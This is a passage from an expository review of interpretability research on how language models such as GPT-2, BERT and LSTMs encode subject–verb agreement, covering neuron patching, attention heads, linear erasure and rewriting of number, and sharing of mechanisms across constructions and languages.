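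In "The kids gently", copying the whole vector at "kids" produces the total effect at layer 0 and no effect at the final layer. In between, the result depends on how much the later positions have yet to take from "kids". One mechanism could then produce both shapes. Suppose that the influence of single neurons grows with depth in every sentence, with values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at four successive depths, and that the share of the information still to be passed on is 100%, 90%, 70% and 0%. Multiplying the two gives 1, 1.8, 2.1 and 0, which peaks in the upper-middle layers and then falls to zero. (These numbers are invented, and the account leaves the separate peak at layer 0 unexplained.)

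Several other findings fit this account. A single adverb after the subject changes the shape just as a whole clause does, because the prompt no longer ends with the subject. "The friend that the lawyers" has a relative clause and an extra noun, but it behaves like "The athlete" because it also ends with the subject.

XLNet also fits this explanation. It predicts each word at that word's own position, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes an input, target_mapping, that selects which tokens to predict. XLNet therefore never predicts the verb from the subject's position, even in simple agreement. Changing the subject's final-layer vector should have no effect in any structure, and the measured effects at that layer do approach zero in all of them. Training on many word orders may also have mattered, but it is not needed to explain why XLNet lacks the rising shape.

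Some evidence suggests that adjacency also matters for another reason. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) found that BERT models also show two patterns of effects across layers, depending on whether the subject and verb are adjacent. The explanation for GPT-2 cannot account for this difference, because BERT predicts a hidden verb at the verb's own position. But Mueller and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from their results whether the models have two mechanisms or one whose output they use differently in different sentences.

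GPT-2 may still have two mechanisms, but the layer curves do not establish this. A fairer comparison would replace neurons at the last word before the verb in every structure. If the final layers turn number into a verb form in the same way each time, neurons in those layers should have similar effects at "gently" and "athlete", and many of the same neurons should be involved.

### Do different structures use the same neurons?

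Two structures can have similar curves without relying on the same neurons. Finlayson and colleagues therefore took the top 5% of neurons in each layer for each structure and counted how many each pair of structures shared. Two random selections of that size would share 5% of their neurons on average.

They compared the overlaps with a prediction of how similar the structures should be, based on seven features, including the number of words between subject and verb, the presence of adverbs, and whether any second noun was singular or plural. They scaled both the predicted similarities and the overlaps from 0 to 100 and added up the differences over all pairs of structures. GPT-2 Medium came closest to the prediction at layer 21 of 24, with a total difference of 443. The total was 510 for the best layer of Transformer-XL and 486 for the best layer of XLNet. Counting singular and plural second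 nouns separately gives nine structures and 36 pairs, so the GPT-2 difference is about 12 points per pair.

The researchers say this matches human intuitions about syntax well, but those intuitions were their own list of features, and they did not ask other people to judge the sentences. They also doubled the weight of distance after their first version made agreement within a relative clause look too similar to agreement across a phrase. They then reported the best-fitting layer for each model.

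Two of the seven features are whether anything separates the subject from the verb and how many words do. If replacing neurons at the subject favours different neurons depending on whether the subject is the last word, that alone would improve the match. The overlaps are good evidence that GPT-2 uses some of the same neurons in different structures, but weaker evidence that it groups structures as a linguist would.

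In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, overlap generally increased up to the upper-middle layers and fell to almost zero in the final layer. The position of the replaced neurons probably explains the drop too. If every final-layer effect is zero when words separate the subject from the verb, the "top" neurons for those structures are arbitrary.

XLNet's overlaps were smaller and noisier, even though its curves were similar across all structures. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that a unified mechanism should have produced high overlap everywhere. In Transformer-XL, overlap was generally higher, and relative clauses with a singular noun overlapped more with prepositional phrases than with relative clauses containing a plural noun. Whether the second noun was singular or plural seemed to affect overlap in that model more than the kind of phrase it was in.

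### Attention heads

The study's results for attention heads were inconclusive. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers set each head to the value it has when the subject's number is swapped. The heads with the largest effects, both positive and negative, were mostly in the upper-middle layers, but few heads behaved consistently across structures. Head 9 of layer 10 had a negative effect in most structures where words separated the subject and verb. Head 11 of layer 11 had the most consistently positive effect, but it was small. The heads' effects summed to nearly zero for most structures, and the researchers thought the effects might be noise.

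Attention heads must still take part in agreement when other words separate the subject from the verb, because only they can carry information from the subject to a later word. The results were probably weak because the intervention, following Vig and colleagues, copied attention weights, which do not include the information that a head passes on. A head at "cabinets" could give "key" and "keys" the same weight and still pass on singular information from one and plural information from the other. Copying its weights would then have no effect, however important the head was.

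The researchers instead set each head to zero. This gave more consistent results, though zeroing a head also removes anything else it contributes. The strongest effects came from head 10 of layer 0, which always attended to the second word of the prompt. Head 8 of layer 2 always attended to the fifth. Finlayson and colleagues inferred that lower-layer attention may depend on word position rather than sentence structure. The templates cannot distinguish these explanations for the head in layer 0, because the second word is a noun in all six structures and the subject in five, so a head that attended to the first noun would attend to the same words. The fifth word is sometimes a noun and sometimes an adverb ("deliberately"), which makes a positional explanation more plausible for the head in layer 2.

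Zeroing heads in the top layers also had consistently positive effects, except in sentences with adverbs, but no single head stood out. Five years later, it was still largely unexplored how much different structures share attention heads, according to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

### What single neurons cannot show

All the neuron results in the study come from changing one neuron at a time, with the others starting from their original values. A neuron that has no effect when changed alone may still matter in combination with others, like components A and B in Heimersheim and Nanda's example. Finlayson and colleagues suggested intervening on groups of neurons as future work.

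Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) found that single neurons in language models have substantial nonlinear effects on the output, and that these effects differ from neuron to neuron. The effect of moving a neuron from its singular to its plural value therefore does not reliably predict the effect of a larger or smaller change. Their method, Distributed Sparse Interventions, accounts for these nonlinearities and for interactions between neurons in different layers.

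Mueller and colleagues ran the group experiment for simple agreement on a 24-layer GPT-2 with 25,600 neurons, including the embeddings. They ranked the neurons by their individual effects and replaced them cumulatively, 128 at a time, starting with the strongest. They needed 17.5% of the neurons, or 4,480, to match the total effect. The effect kept growing past the total effect until they had replaced 25%. Since replacing all the neurons gives exactly the total effect, replacing the other 75% must reduce the effect overall. An average over the top 5% of each layer leaves out neurons that work against the correct verb.

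Copying all 1,024 coordinates of the subject's embedding, only 4% of the neurons, reproduces the total effect exactly. Choosing neurons by their individual effects took 4,480 to do the same, more than four times as many.

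## What happens when number information is erased or rewritten?

Besides copying a neuron's value from another sentence, researchers have switched neurons off, erased grammatical number from whole activations, and rewritten singular as plural. The first of these experiments used LSTMs and came before Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models. Later experiments used BERT and reversed its choice of verb in most sentences.

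### Correcting an LSTM and switching off its units

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied a publicly available LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units each. They trained probes to predict the upcoming verb's number from the network's activations at each word. In sentences where the network later chose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor appeared.

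The researchers therefore tried to repair the information at that point. They paused the network after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct number, and nudged the activations in the direction that reduced the probe's error. The network then processed the rest of the sentence without further intervention. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions with random words of the same grammatical type.

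The first gain comes from only 41 natural sentences, with 35 correct answers instead of 32. The 369 nonsense sentences give firmer evidence, with 279 correct instead of 261. The gain shows that the activations the probe reads also influence the verb, but not that the network could have found the correct number itself, because the experimenters supplied it.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, switched off the same network's 1,300 units one at a time by fixing each unit's activation at zero. Two units stood out. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, and a dash marks a drop of less than 10%.

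| Example | Intact network | Unit 776 off | Unit 988 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Without unit 988, the network does little better than chance when a plural noun follows a singular subject. Removing unit 776 has the same effect for plural subjects. Each unit stores a value mainly for subjects of one number, which explains why the network can still handle subjects of the other number when that unit is removed.

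Neither unit matters much when the subject is next to the verb. Ten other units carry the number of the last noun the network read, and switching them off hurt performance on the easy sentences more than switching off random groups of ten. This is more direct evidence for two mechanisms than the layer curves of Finlayson and colleagues, because the two sets of units matter in different sentences.

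The network also has a way to protect the stored number from later nouns. An LSTM unit updates its memory by the rule

new memory = f × old memory + i × new candidate,

where f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each word. Another unit, 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb. Its connections to both number units push f towards 1 and i towards 0, so that "cars" does not overwrite the number of "boy". The evidence for this role comes mostly from the unit's activity and connections. Lakretz and colleagues did switch off a group of units that track sentence structure, including 1150, and accuracy fell in sentences with an intervening noun.

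### Erasing a property

Switching off a unit removes everything the unit carries, and it can miss information that is spread over many units. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method that removes directions in activation space instead. They call it iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. For grammatical number it works as follows:

1. Collect activations, label them "singular" or "plural", and train a linear probe on them. The probe's weights define a direction w, which the researcher scales to length 1.
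2. Remove the part of each activation h that lies along w, by computing h′ = h − (w · h)w. The probe now gives every activation the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common label.

One round of erasure is rarely enough to remove number information. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, with an average of (1, 1) for singular subjects and (−1, −1) for plural ones, and that the second is much noisier. The first probe will rely almost entirely on the first coordinate. After that coordinate is removed, the averages still differ in the second, so another probe can use it to predict number. Removing the second coordinate as well erases everything in the activations.

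Removing the direction that joins the two averages works better in this example. It makes the averages coincide in one step and preserves any information the activations hold along the direction (1, −1). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) applied this approach, called mean projection, to gender in word vectors. One projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the vectors less.

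INLP also removes only what a linear probe can find. In the original experiments with word vectors, it cut a linear probe's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a probe with a hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear and might recover information in the same way.

### Does the model need what was erased?

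Elazar and colleagues used INLP to test which properties BERT needs to predict words, and called the method amnesic probing. Because any deletion can hurt the model's predictions, they included two controls. One deletes the same number of random directions. The other supplies the correct value of the deleted property as an extra input and retrains the final word-prediction step, to see whether the property alone makes up for the loss.

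Deleting coarse part-of-speech information passes both controls. It left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 61.9%, while deleting random directions left it at 89.7%. Restoring the part-of-speech labels after the deletion raised accuracy to 97.3%. The results were weaker for labels that describe grammatical dependencies between words. INLP had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and restoring the labels raised accuracy only to 73.8%, so the deletion must have destroyed other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that mean projection and LEACE, another linear erasure method, passed its information controls in two settings, unlike INLP.

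In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied amnesic probing to agreement, using Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences. They hid the verb from BERT and erased number information either at the subject or at the hidden verb's position. The table shows how many percentage points BERT's agreement accuracy fell.

| Layer | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
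|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased at the subject | 32 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erased at the verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Above layer 0, deleting random directions lowered performance by at most one point. BERT therefore depends on number information at the subject in its lower layers and at the verb's position in its last layers.

At layer 8, neither deletion has much effect. Either each position makes up for the loss of the other, or other words are carrying the number information. A further experiment supports the second explanation. Performance fell by about 10 points when the verb's position could not attend to the subject over several layers, and by up to 40 when no word could.

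The directions also differed between the subject and the hidden verb. Erasing the noun directions had no effect at the hidden verb, nor did erasing the verb directions at the subject. A researcher who took the directions from the wrong kind of word would have concluded that BERT did not use number information.

An unchanged score can also mislead in other ways. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) erased both features that the correct answers to an inference task depended on, and accuracy barely changed.

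### Moving the verb into the wrong clause

Agreement depends on sentence structure as well as the number of each noun. To choose "is" in "The skater that the officers love is happy", BERT must treat the verb as outside the relative clause "that the officers love". In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT uses this boundary.

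They used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. Their method, AlterRep, then rewrote this information instead of erasing it. To push the hidden verb's activation "inside" the clause, they flipped the sign of its component along each direction where it pointed "outside", then multiplied all eight components by four. To push it "outside", they flipped the components that pointed "inside" instead.

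The design separates clause structure from number. The sentences used to find the directions were all in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural. The same words also appeared inside and outside clauses, as in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

If an intervention makes BERT treat the verb after "The skater that the officers love" as part of the relative clause, BERT should match the verb to "officers" and predict "are". In "The skater that the officer loves", both nouns are singular, so the same intervention should change nothing. An intervention that simply made the verb plural would cause errors in both sentences.

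BERT behaved largely as predicted. Before any intervention, it gave the wrong form an average of 8% of the probability shared between "is" and "are" when the two nouns differed in number. Changing its representation to place the verb inside the relative clause raised this by up to 14 points, at layer 7. Placing the verb outside the clause lowered it by at most 2 points, at layer 6, which is within the margin of error. The low initial error left little room for improvement, however, and in sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the probability of error fell by up to 16 points. Predictions did not change significantly in sentences without attractors or in sentences without relative clauses. Interventions along random directions did not reproduce the pattern.

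Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. BERT's representation of clause boundaries therefore seems partly general and partly specific to each construction.

Probes could decode the clause boundary from every layer, but the intervention worked only in layers 5 to 8. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT relies on number information at the verb's position from layer 9 onwards. By then, it has probably determined which noun the verb should match, which would explain why moving the boundary no longer works.

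Even at layer 7, the error probability is only about 22%, so BERT usually still prefers the correct verb. The clause boundary that linear probes find at the verb influences agreement but does not fully determine it. BERT may also store the boundary at other words, or in a form that linear probes cannot find.

### Reversing the subject's number

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, got a much larger effect by rewriting number directly. They ran INLP on BERT's activations at the subject to find a few perpendicular directions b₁, …, bₖ that carry number. If λⱼ is an activation's coordinate along bⱼ, the altered activation is

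h̃ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ).

Setting α = 1 makes the coordinates zero, which erases number information. Setting α = 2 flips each coordinate from λ to −λ, which should encode the opposite number.

If the intervention only erases number, BERT's accuracy should fall to about 50%, and if it reverses number, accuracy should fall towards zero.

BERT chose the correct verb in 91.7% of sentences before the intervention. When Hao and Linzen altered the layer 8 activations at every word, accuracy fell to 15.4%. When they altered only the subject's activations, it fell to 57.5%. Both interventions used the strongest setting they tried, eight directions and α = 5, which turns each λ into −4λ, reversing its sign and quadrupling its magnitude. The experiment therefore shows that these directions can control the verb, but the altered activations may be more extreme than any that BERT produces on real sentences.

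The positions that mattered varied by sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" reveals the subject's number, and altering that position alone in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Altering "author" had no effect there, either alone or together with "admires".

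Hao and Linzen conclude that BERT spreads number over more positions when a sentence contains more than one cue. Their result could also mean that the intervention failed to change the number of "admires". They had fitted the directions to subjects, which are nouns, and Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs.

The same difference explains why directions fitted to subjects had no effect in the top layers (10 to 12), even when Hao and Linzen altered every word. When they fitted the directions at the main verb's position instead, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%. They got results similar to their main ones from 25 other BERT models, each trained from a different random starting point.

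To check for side effects, they altered words other than nouns and verbs along the number directions. BERT predicted those words as well as before, whereas altering them along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 52.8. This is good evidence that the intervention does not cause general damage. However, the size of the change depends on λ, so a word with almost no number component hardly changes. The check also does not show whether the intervention changes a noun's meaning or its role in the sentence.

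### Necessity and sufficiency

Switching off or erasing something in the model tests whether the model needs it to choose the right verb, while copying or rewriting it tests whether changing it is enough to change the verb.

| Intervention | What a change in the verb shows | Why there might be no change |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a value from another sentence | The copied part can shift the verb while the rest of the model processes the original sentence | The part matters only in combination with others |
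| Switching off a unit | The model needs something the unit carries, or zero is a disruptive value | Other units carry the same information |
| Erasing a property | The model needs something along the deleted directions | The property survives elsewhere or in nonlinear form |
| Rewriting a property | The chosen directions can control the verb | The directions are wrong, or other words still carry the original value |

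Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared erasing with rewriting on agreement in BERT. They used the same probes for both, so the methods differed only in what they did with the directions. They then measured the result with a separate probe. After rewriting, that probe should predict the opposite number with near-total confidence, and after erasing, it should give singular and plural equal probability. In the final layer, rewriting scored 1.00 and erasing scored 0.33, where 1 is complete success. The two methods disturbed information about the number of the noun before the verb to a similar extent.

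Canby and colleagues suggest that erasing number does badly because it creates an activation that no real sentence could produce. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a sentence with the opposite number, but every English noun is either singular or plural, so no change of noun gives a sentence without number. The probe used to judge the result was trained only on singular and plural examples, so its outputs for anything else are hard to interpret. The low score may therefore be due to the probe as well as the erasure.

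Erasing number information may sometimes also rewrite it. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found that removing plural features from a small model's activations made it produce singular verbs, which suggests that the model treats singular as the absence of plural.

Erasing can also take more directions than rewriting. Lasri and colleagues had to remove 17 to 70 directions from noun representations, depending on the layer, before a linear probe could no longer detect the nouns' number. Hao and Linzen reversed the verb's number using eight. Erasing has to remove every trace of number that a probe can find, while rewriting only has to make the new value outweigh what remains of the old one.

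Hao and Linzen's large effect does not conflict with the small ones that Finlayson and colleagues reported, although Hao and Linzen contrast the two. Finlayson and colleagues changed one neuron at a time. Copying the subject's whole embedding from one sentence to the other would reverse GPT-2's choice too, whenever it gets both sentences right. Hao and Linzen show that, in BERT, changing only eight of 768 directions can be enough.

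The LSTM results differ more sharply from those on transformers. Switching off one LSTM unit can reduce agreement to chance, whereas Mueller and colleagues had to copy thousands of neurons in GPT-2 to match the total effect. Part of the gap comes from the choice of test, since switching off a unit tests whether the network needs it, while copying neurons tests whether they are enough to change its answer. The architectures may account for the rest. An LSTM has to carry the subject's number through every intervening word in its running state, so it can't easily recover when the unit that holds the number is switched off. In a transformer, later positions can attend to the subject directly, and several of them can hold its number at once.

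## Do constructions and languages share one agreement mechanism?

Language models trained on several languages use some of the same parts for agreement in each language, and usually more of them when the languages have similar grammar. The amount of sharing found depends on whether researchers compare individual neurons, attention heads, or subspaces, which are sets of directions in activation space.

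These measures can disagree. Suppose a model stores number in two neurons, along the direction (1, 1) for English and (1, −1) for French. The languages share both neurons, but the directions are perpendicular, so changing an activation along the English direction has no effect on French number. Two languages could also share a direction that depends slightly on each of thousands of neurons, and the lists of the most important neurons for each language might still overlap little. If two languages share an attention head, that head moves information between words in both, but the information may differ.

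### The same neurons

Finlayson and colleagues found that different English structures rely on some of the same neurons in GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues translated some of Finlayson's sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish, and measured the indirect effects of single neurons in multilingual BERT and in XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word. For each language and structure, they listed the 30 neurons with the largest effects, then counted how many neurons each pair of lists shared.

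XGLM has 25,600 neurons, so two random lists of 30 would share 30 × 30 / 25,600 = 0.035 neurons on average. In multilingual BERT, which has 9,984 neurons, the average is 0.09, and the probability of sharing at least one is 8.6%. These baselines are easy to exceed, because influential neurons may cluster in a few layers. If both lists were drawn at random from a single XGLM layer of 1,024 neurons, they would share 0.88 neurons on average.

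A better control used other kinds of prediction. The English agreement neurons barely overlapped with the top neurons for completing common word pairs, such as "police officer", or for matching nouns to plausible adjectives, as in "red apple". So the agreement neurons do not simply affect every prediction.

In XGLM, the overlap in neurons between languages was above chance for all structures, but far below the overlap between structures within one language. Two languages also shared no more neurons for the same structure than for different ones. In multilingual BERT, most overlaps between languages were not statistically significant.

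Vocabulary may be part of the reason. When the researchers replaced the English nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones, the list of top neurons for the same structure changed. Some of these neurons therefore seem to depend on particular words, which would reduce the overlap between languages even if the model handled number identically in each. English and French shared the most neurons, although German and Dutch are more closely related to English. Mueller and colleagues point out that English and French share many words and often have the same word order.

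For simple agreement, multilingual BERT's total effect was close to zero, so changing the subject's number hardly changed the model's preference between the verb forms. But when the researchers replaced only the neurons with the largest effects, the indirect effect reached about 340. They concluded that many neurons are sensitive to agreement while many others weakly counteract them, and that behavioural tests therefore underestimate how sensitive masked models are to syntax.

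However, the large effect does not require strongly specialised neurons. In English it peaked when the researchers replaced 864 neurons (8.7%). If these contributed equally, each would multiply the ratio of plural to singular verb by only 1.007. The experiment shows that grammatical number reaches neurons that can change the verb. But in an ordinary sentence all the neurons change together, and multilingual BERT's preference between singular and plural verbs stays weak.

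### Neurons that respond to agreement errors

Probes had already suggested that languages share neurons. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) covered 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories, and found significant overlap between languages in the neurons that encode a given category. The amount of overlap varied with the category, how closely related the languages were and how much training data each had. The study did not test whether models use the information these neurons encode.

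Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues compared many more kinds of grammar in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026). They used seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and BLiMP, which has 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they ran the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences through each model and recorded the absolute value of every neuron's activation at the last token. They then kept the 1% of neurons with the largest t-statistic (the difference between the grammatical and ungrammatical averages divided by its standard error).

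This method selects neurons by comparing correct and incorrect forms rather than singular and plural ones, so it could pick a neuron that responds to any ill-fitting word ending, even if that neuron doesn't encode the subject's number. The selection was reliable, though. When the researchers repeated it on separate halves of the sentences, the two sets shared 63% to 95% of their neurons, depending on the phenomenon.

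To test whether the models depend on these neurons, the researchers set them to zero and measured accuracy on sentences they had not used to select the neurons. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a random 1% of neurons. The gap was smaller when they used an average activation instead of zero (7.9 against 5.8 points) and when they switched off 5% of the neurons (15.2 against 12.7). The effect also varied greatly between models, with an average drop of 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B, a multilingual model from Google, but only 0.8 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B.

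These experiments tested whether each phenomenon depends on its own neurons, but not whether two phenomena depend on the neurons they share. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analyses as primarily correlational. A direct test would switch off only the neurons common to subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement and check whether the model gets worse at both.

The table shows the average percentage of selected neurons that each pair of phenomena shares. Random selection would give 1%. Determiner–noun agreement is the match in "this book" and "these books", and anaphor agreement is the match between a word like "himself" and the noun it refers to. The English figures are averages over seven models, while the Russian and Chinese figures come from Gemma alone.

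| Type of agreement | Same type | Other types of agreement | Other grammar in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English determiner–noun | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| English subject–verb | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| English anaphor | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |
| Russian anaphor | 45.9 | 26.3 | 16.6 |
| Russian noun phrase | 39.3 | 26.3 | 19.2 |
| Russian subject–predicate | 21.4 | 22.3 | 15.6 |
| Chinese anaphor number | 31.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
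| Chinese classifier–noun | 10.9 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Chinese anaphor gender | 8.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

In English, different types of agreement share 15% to 23% of their neurons, far above the 1% baseline. But agreement also shares 6% to 8% with unrelated grammar. In a further control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, keeping the sentence grammatical. The neurons that responded overlapped by 13.3% with the agreement neurons, which sets a higher baseline. English agreement may still be its own category, but the evidence is weaker than a comparison with 1% suggests.

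The Russian results are similar, with a smaller gap between agreement and other grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues report that the pattern also holds in Chinese, but their Chinese figures show substantial sharing only within each type. Classifier–noun agreement shares fewer neurons with the other types than expected by chance. This is unsurprising because Chinese verbs do not agree with their subjects, and the choice of classifier (a word like "sheet" in "two sheets of paper") depends on the noun's meaning.

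Russian and English agreement share 10.0% of their neurons, about twice the overlap between Russian agreement and other English grammar. Chinese and English agreement share 2.2%. The overlap for the two Chinese anaphor types is about 1%, the level expected by chance.

The researchers then looked only at subject–verb number agreement in Gemma, using sentences from MultiBLiMP 1.0. The overlap in neurons between two languages ranged from zero for Tamil and Breton to 71.8% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Among 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, those with more similar syntax tended to share more neurons, with a rank correlation of 0.46 over 1,586 pairs. Each language appears in dozens of those pairs, so they provide much less evidence than 1,586 independent pairs would.

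### The same attention heads

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) compared English and Spanish in Gemma 2B. They used activation patching on pairs such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager", and on similar pairs in Spanish. In both languages they found the same three heads, two that pushed the model towards the correct verb and one that pushed against it.

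The model has 144 heads. Two randomly chosen sets of three heads would match about once in 487,000 tries, or once in 9,880 if only the 40 heads in the last five layers were candidates, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the Spanish pairs are not exact counterparts of the English ones. In "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante", making the subject plural also changes the article and the verb inside the relative clause, so a head can pick up grammatical number from more words.

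*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models. Each prompt was a translation of "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", and the source input had a different pronoun. The researchers copied the output of one head at a time and measured how much of the logit difference between the two verb forms it restored. This gave each language a map with one score per head. Within each model, they then correlated the absolute values of these scores for every pair of languages.

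For pairs of languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59, ranging from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which pronouns were swapped and in which direction. Unrelated maps would have an average correlation of zero, so important heads tend to be in the same places across these languages. In BLOOM-1.7B, the only model followed during training, the correlation tended to rise as training went on.

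A high correlation does not mean that most of the important heads are the same. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads. In one language, one head scores 0.5, nine others score 0.1 and the rest score zero. In a second language, the same head scores 0.5, but a different nine score 0.1. The correlation is 0.73, even though the languages share only one of their ten important heads. The correlation can also be positive merely because the important heads lie in the same few layers.

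The correlations also do not show that a head does the same thing in both languages. They use absolute values, so a head that promotes the correct verb in Spanish and suppresses it in Finnish counts as a match. A head that retrieves information about the pronoun for any purpose would also appear in every map. Gidi and colleagues studied only agreement, so they could not compare these correlations with those between agreement and an unrelated task.

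The researchers compared languages whose verbs change with the subject to languages whose verbs don't. Swedish uses "talar" for "speak" whatever the subject, so there is no second verb form to compare. The researchers instead measured how much the logit of the correct form changed. On this measure, languages with changing verbs resembled one another much more than they resembled Swedish, Danish, Norwegian or Chinese. English was closer to the first group when the swap involved "he", which requires "speaks", than when it involved only pronouns that take "speak". This was true in all six models.

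Gidi and colleagues conclude that models reuse the same heads when languages require the same grammatical operation. But the size of the effects could explain part of the pattern. If both pronouns take the same verb form, swapping them may barely change the verb's logit, and the resulting map would be mostly noise. Noisy maps correlate weakly with other maps, even if the same heads handle agreement in both cases.

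For heads among the top 20 in both languages, the researchers also compared how each divides its attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt, and found an average similarity of 0.93. But most of the attention usually goes to the rest of the prompt, so the similarity can be high even when attention to the pronoun differs. For example, the top heads give the pronoun an average of 29% of their attention in languages with changing verbs and 18% in the others, a difference the researchers call stark, yet the cosine similarity of the two average profiles is 0.98.

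### A direction that works elsewhere

Ferrando and Costa-jussà also tested whether English and Spanish share a direction for subject number. Across 50 English sentences, one attention head's output varied most along a direction that separated singular from plural subjects. Adding this direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences made the model prefer plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model's other top predictions mostly stayed the same, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

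Other researchers learn the direction by training. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the language model stays fixed while an optimiser looks for a direction a, of length 1, that makes the following intervention work:

b′ = b + ((s − b) · a) a,

where b is the activation on the base input and s the activation on the source input. This replaces the part of b that lies along a with the corresponding part of s and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged. Training adjusts a until the model gives the answer that fits the source input. The direction can then be tried, without further training, on another construction or language.

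Two languages can partly share a direction. Suppose changing a French subject from singular to plural moves the activation a distance d along some direction, and later layers read number along that direction. Intervening along an English direction at an angle θ to it changes what those layers read by d cos²θ, so at 45 degrees the intervention has half its full effect. Activations in Llama-3.2-3B have 3,072 dimensions. For two random directions in that space, cos²θ averages 1/3,072, so the intervention would have almost no effect.

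*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) applies DAS to syntax beyond agreement. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so the verb still needs an object, such as "him". If the intervention transfers the filler from the first sentence to the second, the model should predict a full stop instead of "him".

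They studied seven constructions of this kind, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked", in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Directions trained on all but one of the constructions also worked on the remaining one, significantly better than on two controls. One control was subject–verb agreement over a similar distance. The other changed whether the verb takes an object ("liked" rather than "ran"), so the model again had to choose between a full stop and "him". This second control shows that the directions do more than make a full stop more likely.

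The transfer was more limited than a purely abstract rule would predict. A direction trained on sentences with "who" worked less well on sentences with "what", even within the same construction. At the filler, training on the same filler word mattered more than training on the same construction. Directions trained on one-clause sentences also lost much of their effect partway through two-clause sentences, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", but regained some of it by the final verb.

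The neuron comparison suggests less sharing between these constructions. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that filler–gap phenomena share only 13.2% of their selected neurons with one another, compared with 5.2% with other categories. These results do not conflict with the others, because they come from different models and a different contrast. A direction that combines many neurons can also transfer well between constructions even if their top 1% of neurons overlap little.

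In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) applied DAS to four models across fifteen languages. They trained directions for subject–verb number, pronoun gender (as in "James lied because he") and one filler–gap construction, although not every language has every construction.

In all three cases, a direction learned in one language also worked in others. It worked significantly less well on the controls, which were the other two constructions and the same sentences with irrelevant continuations ("dog" and "run" instead of "is" and "are"). The number direction therefore doesn't just shift any pair of words or mark syntax in general. It worked less well in other languages than in the original one.

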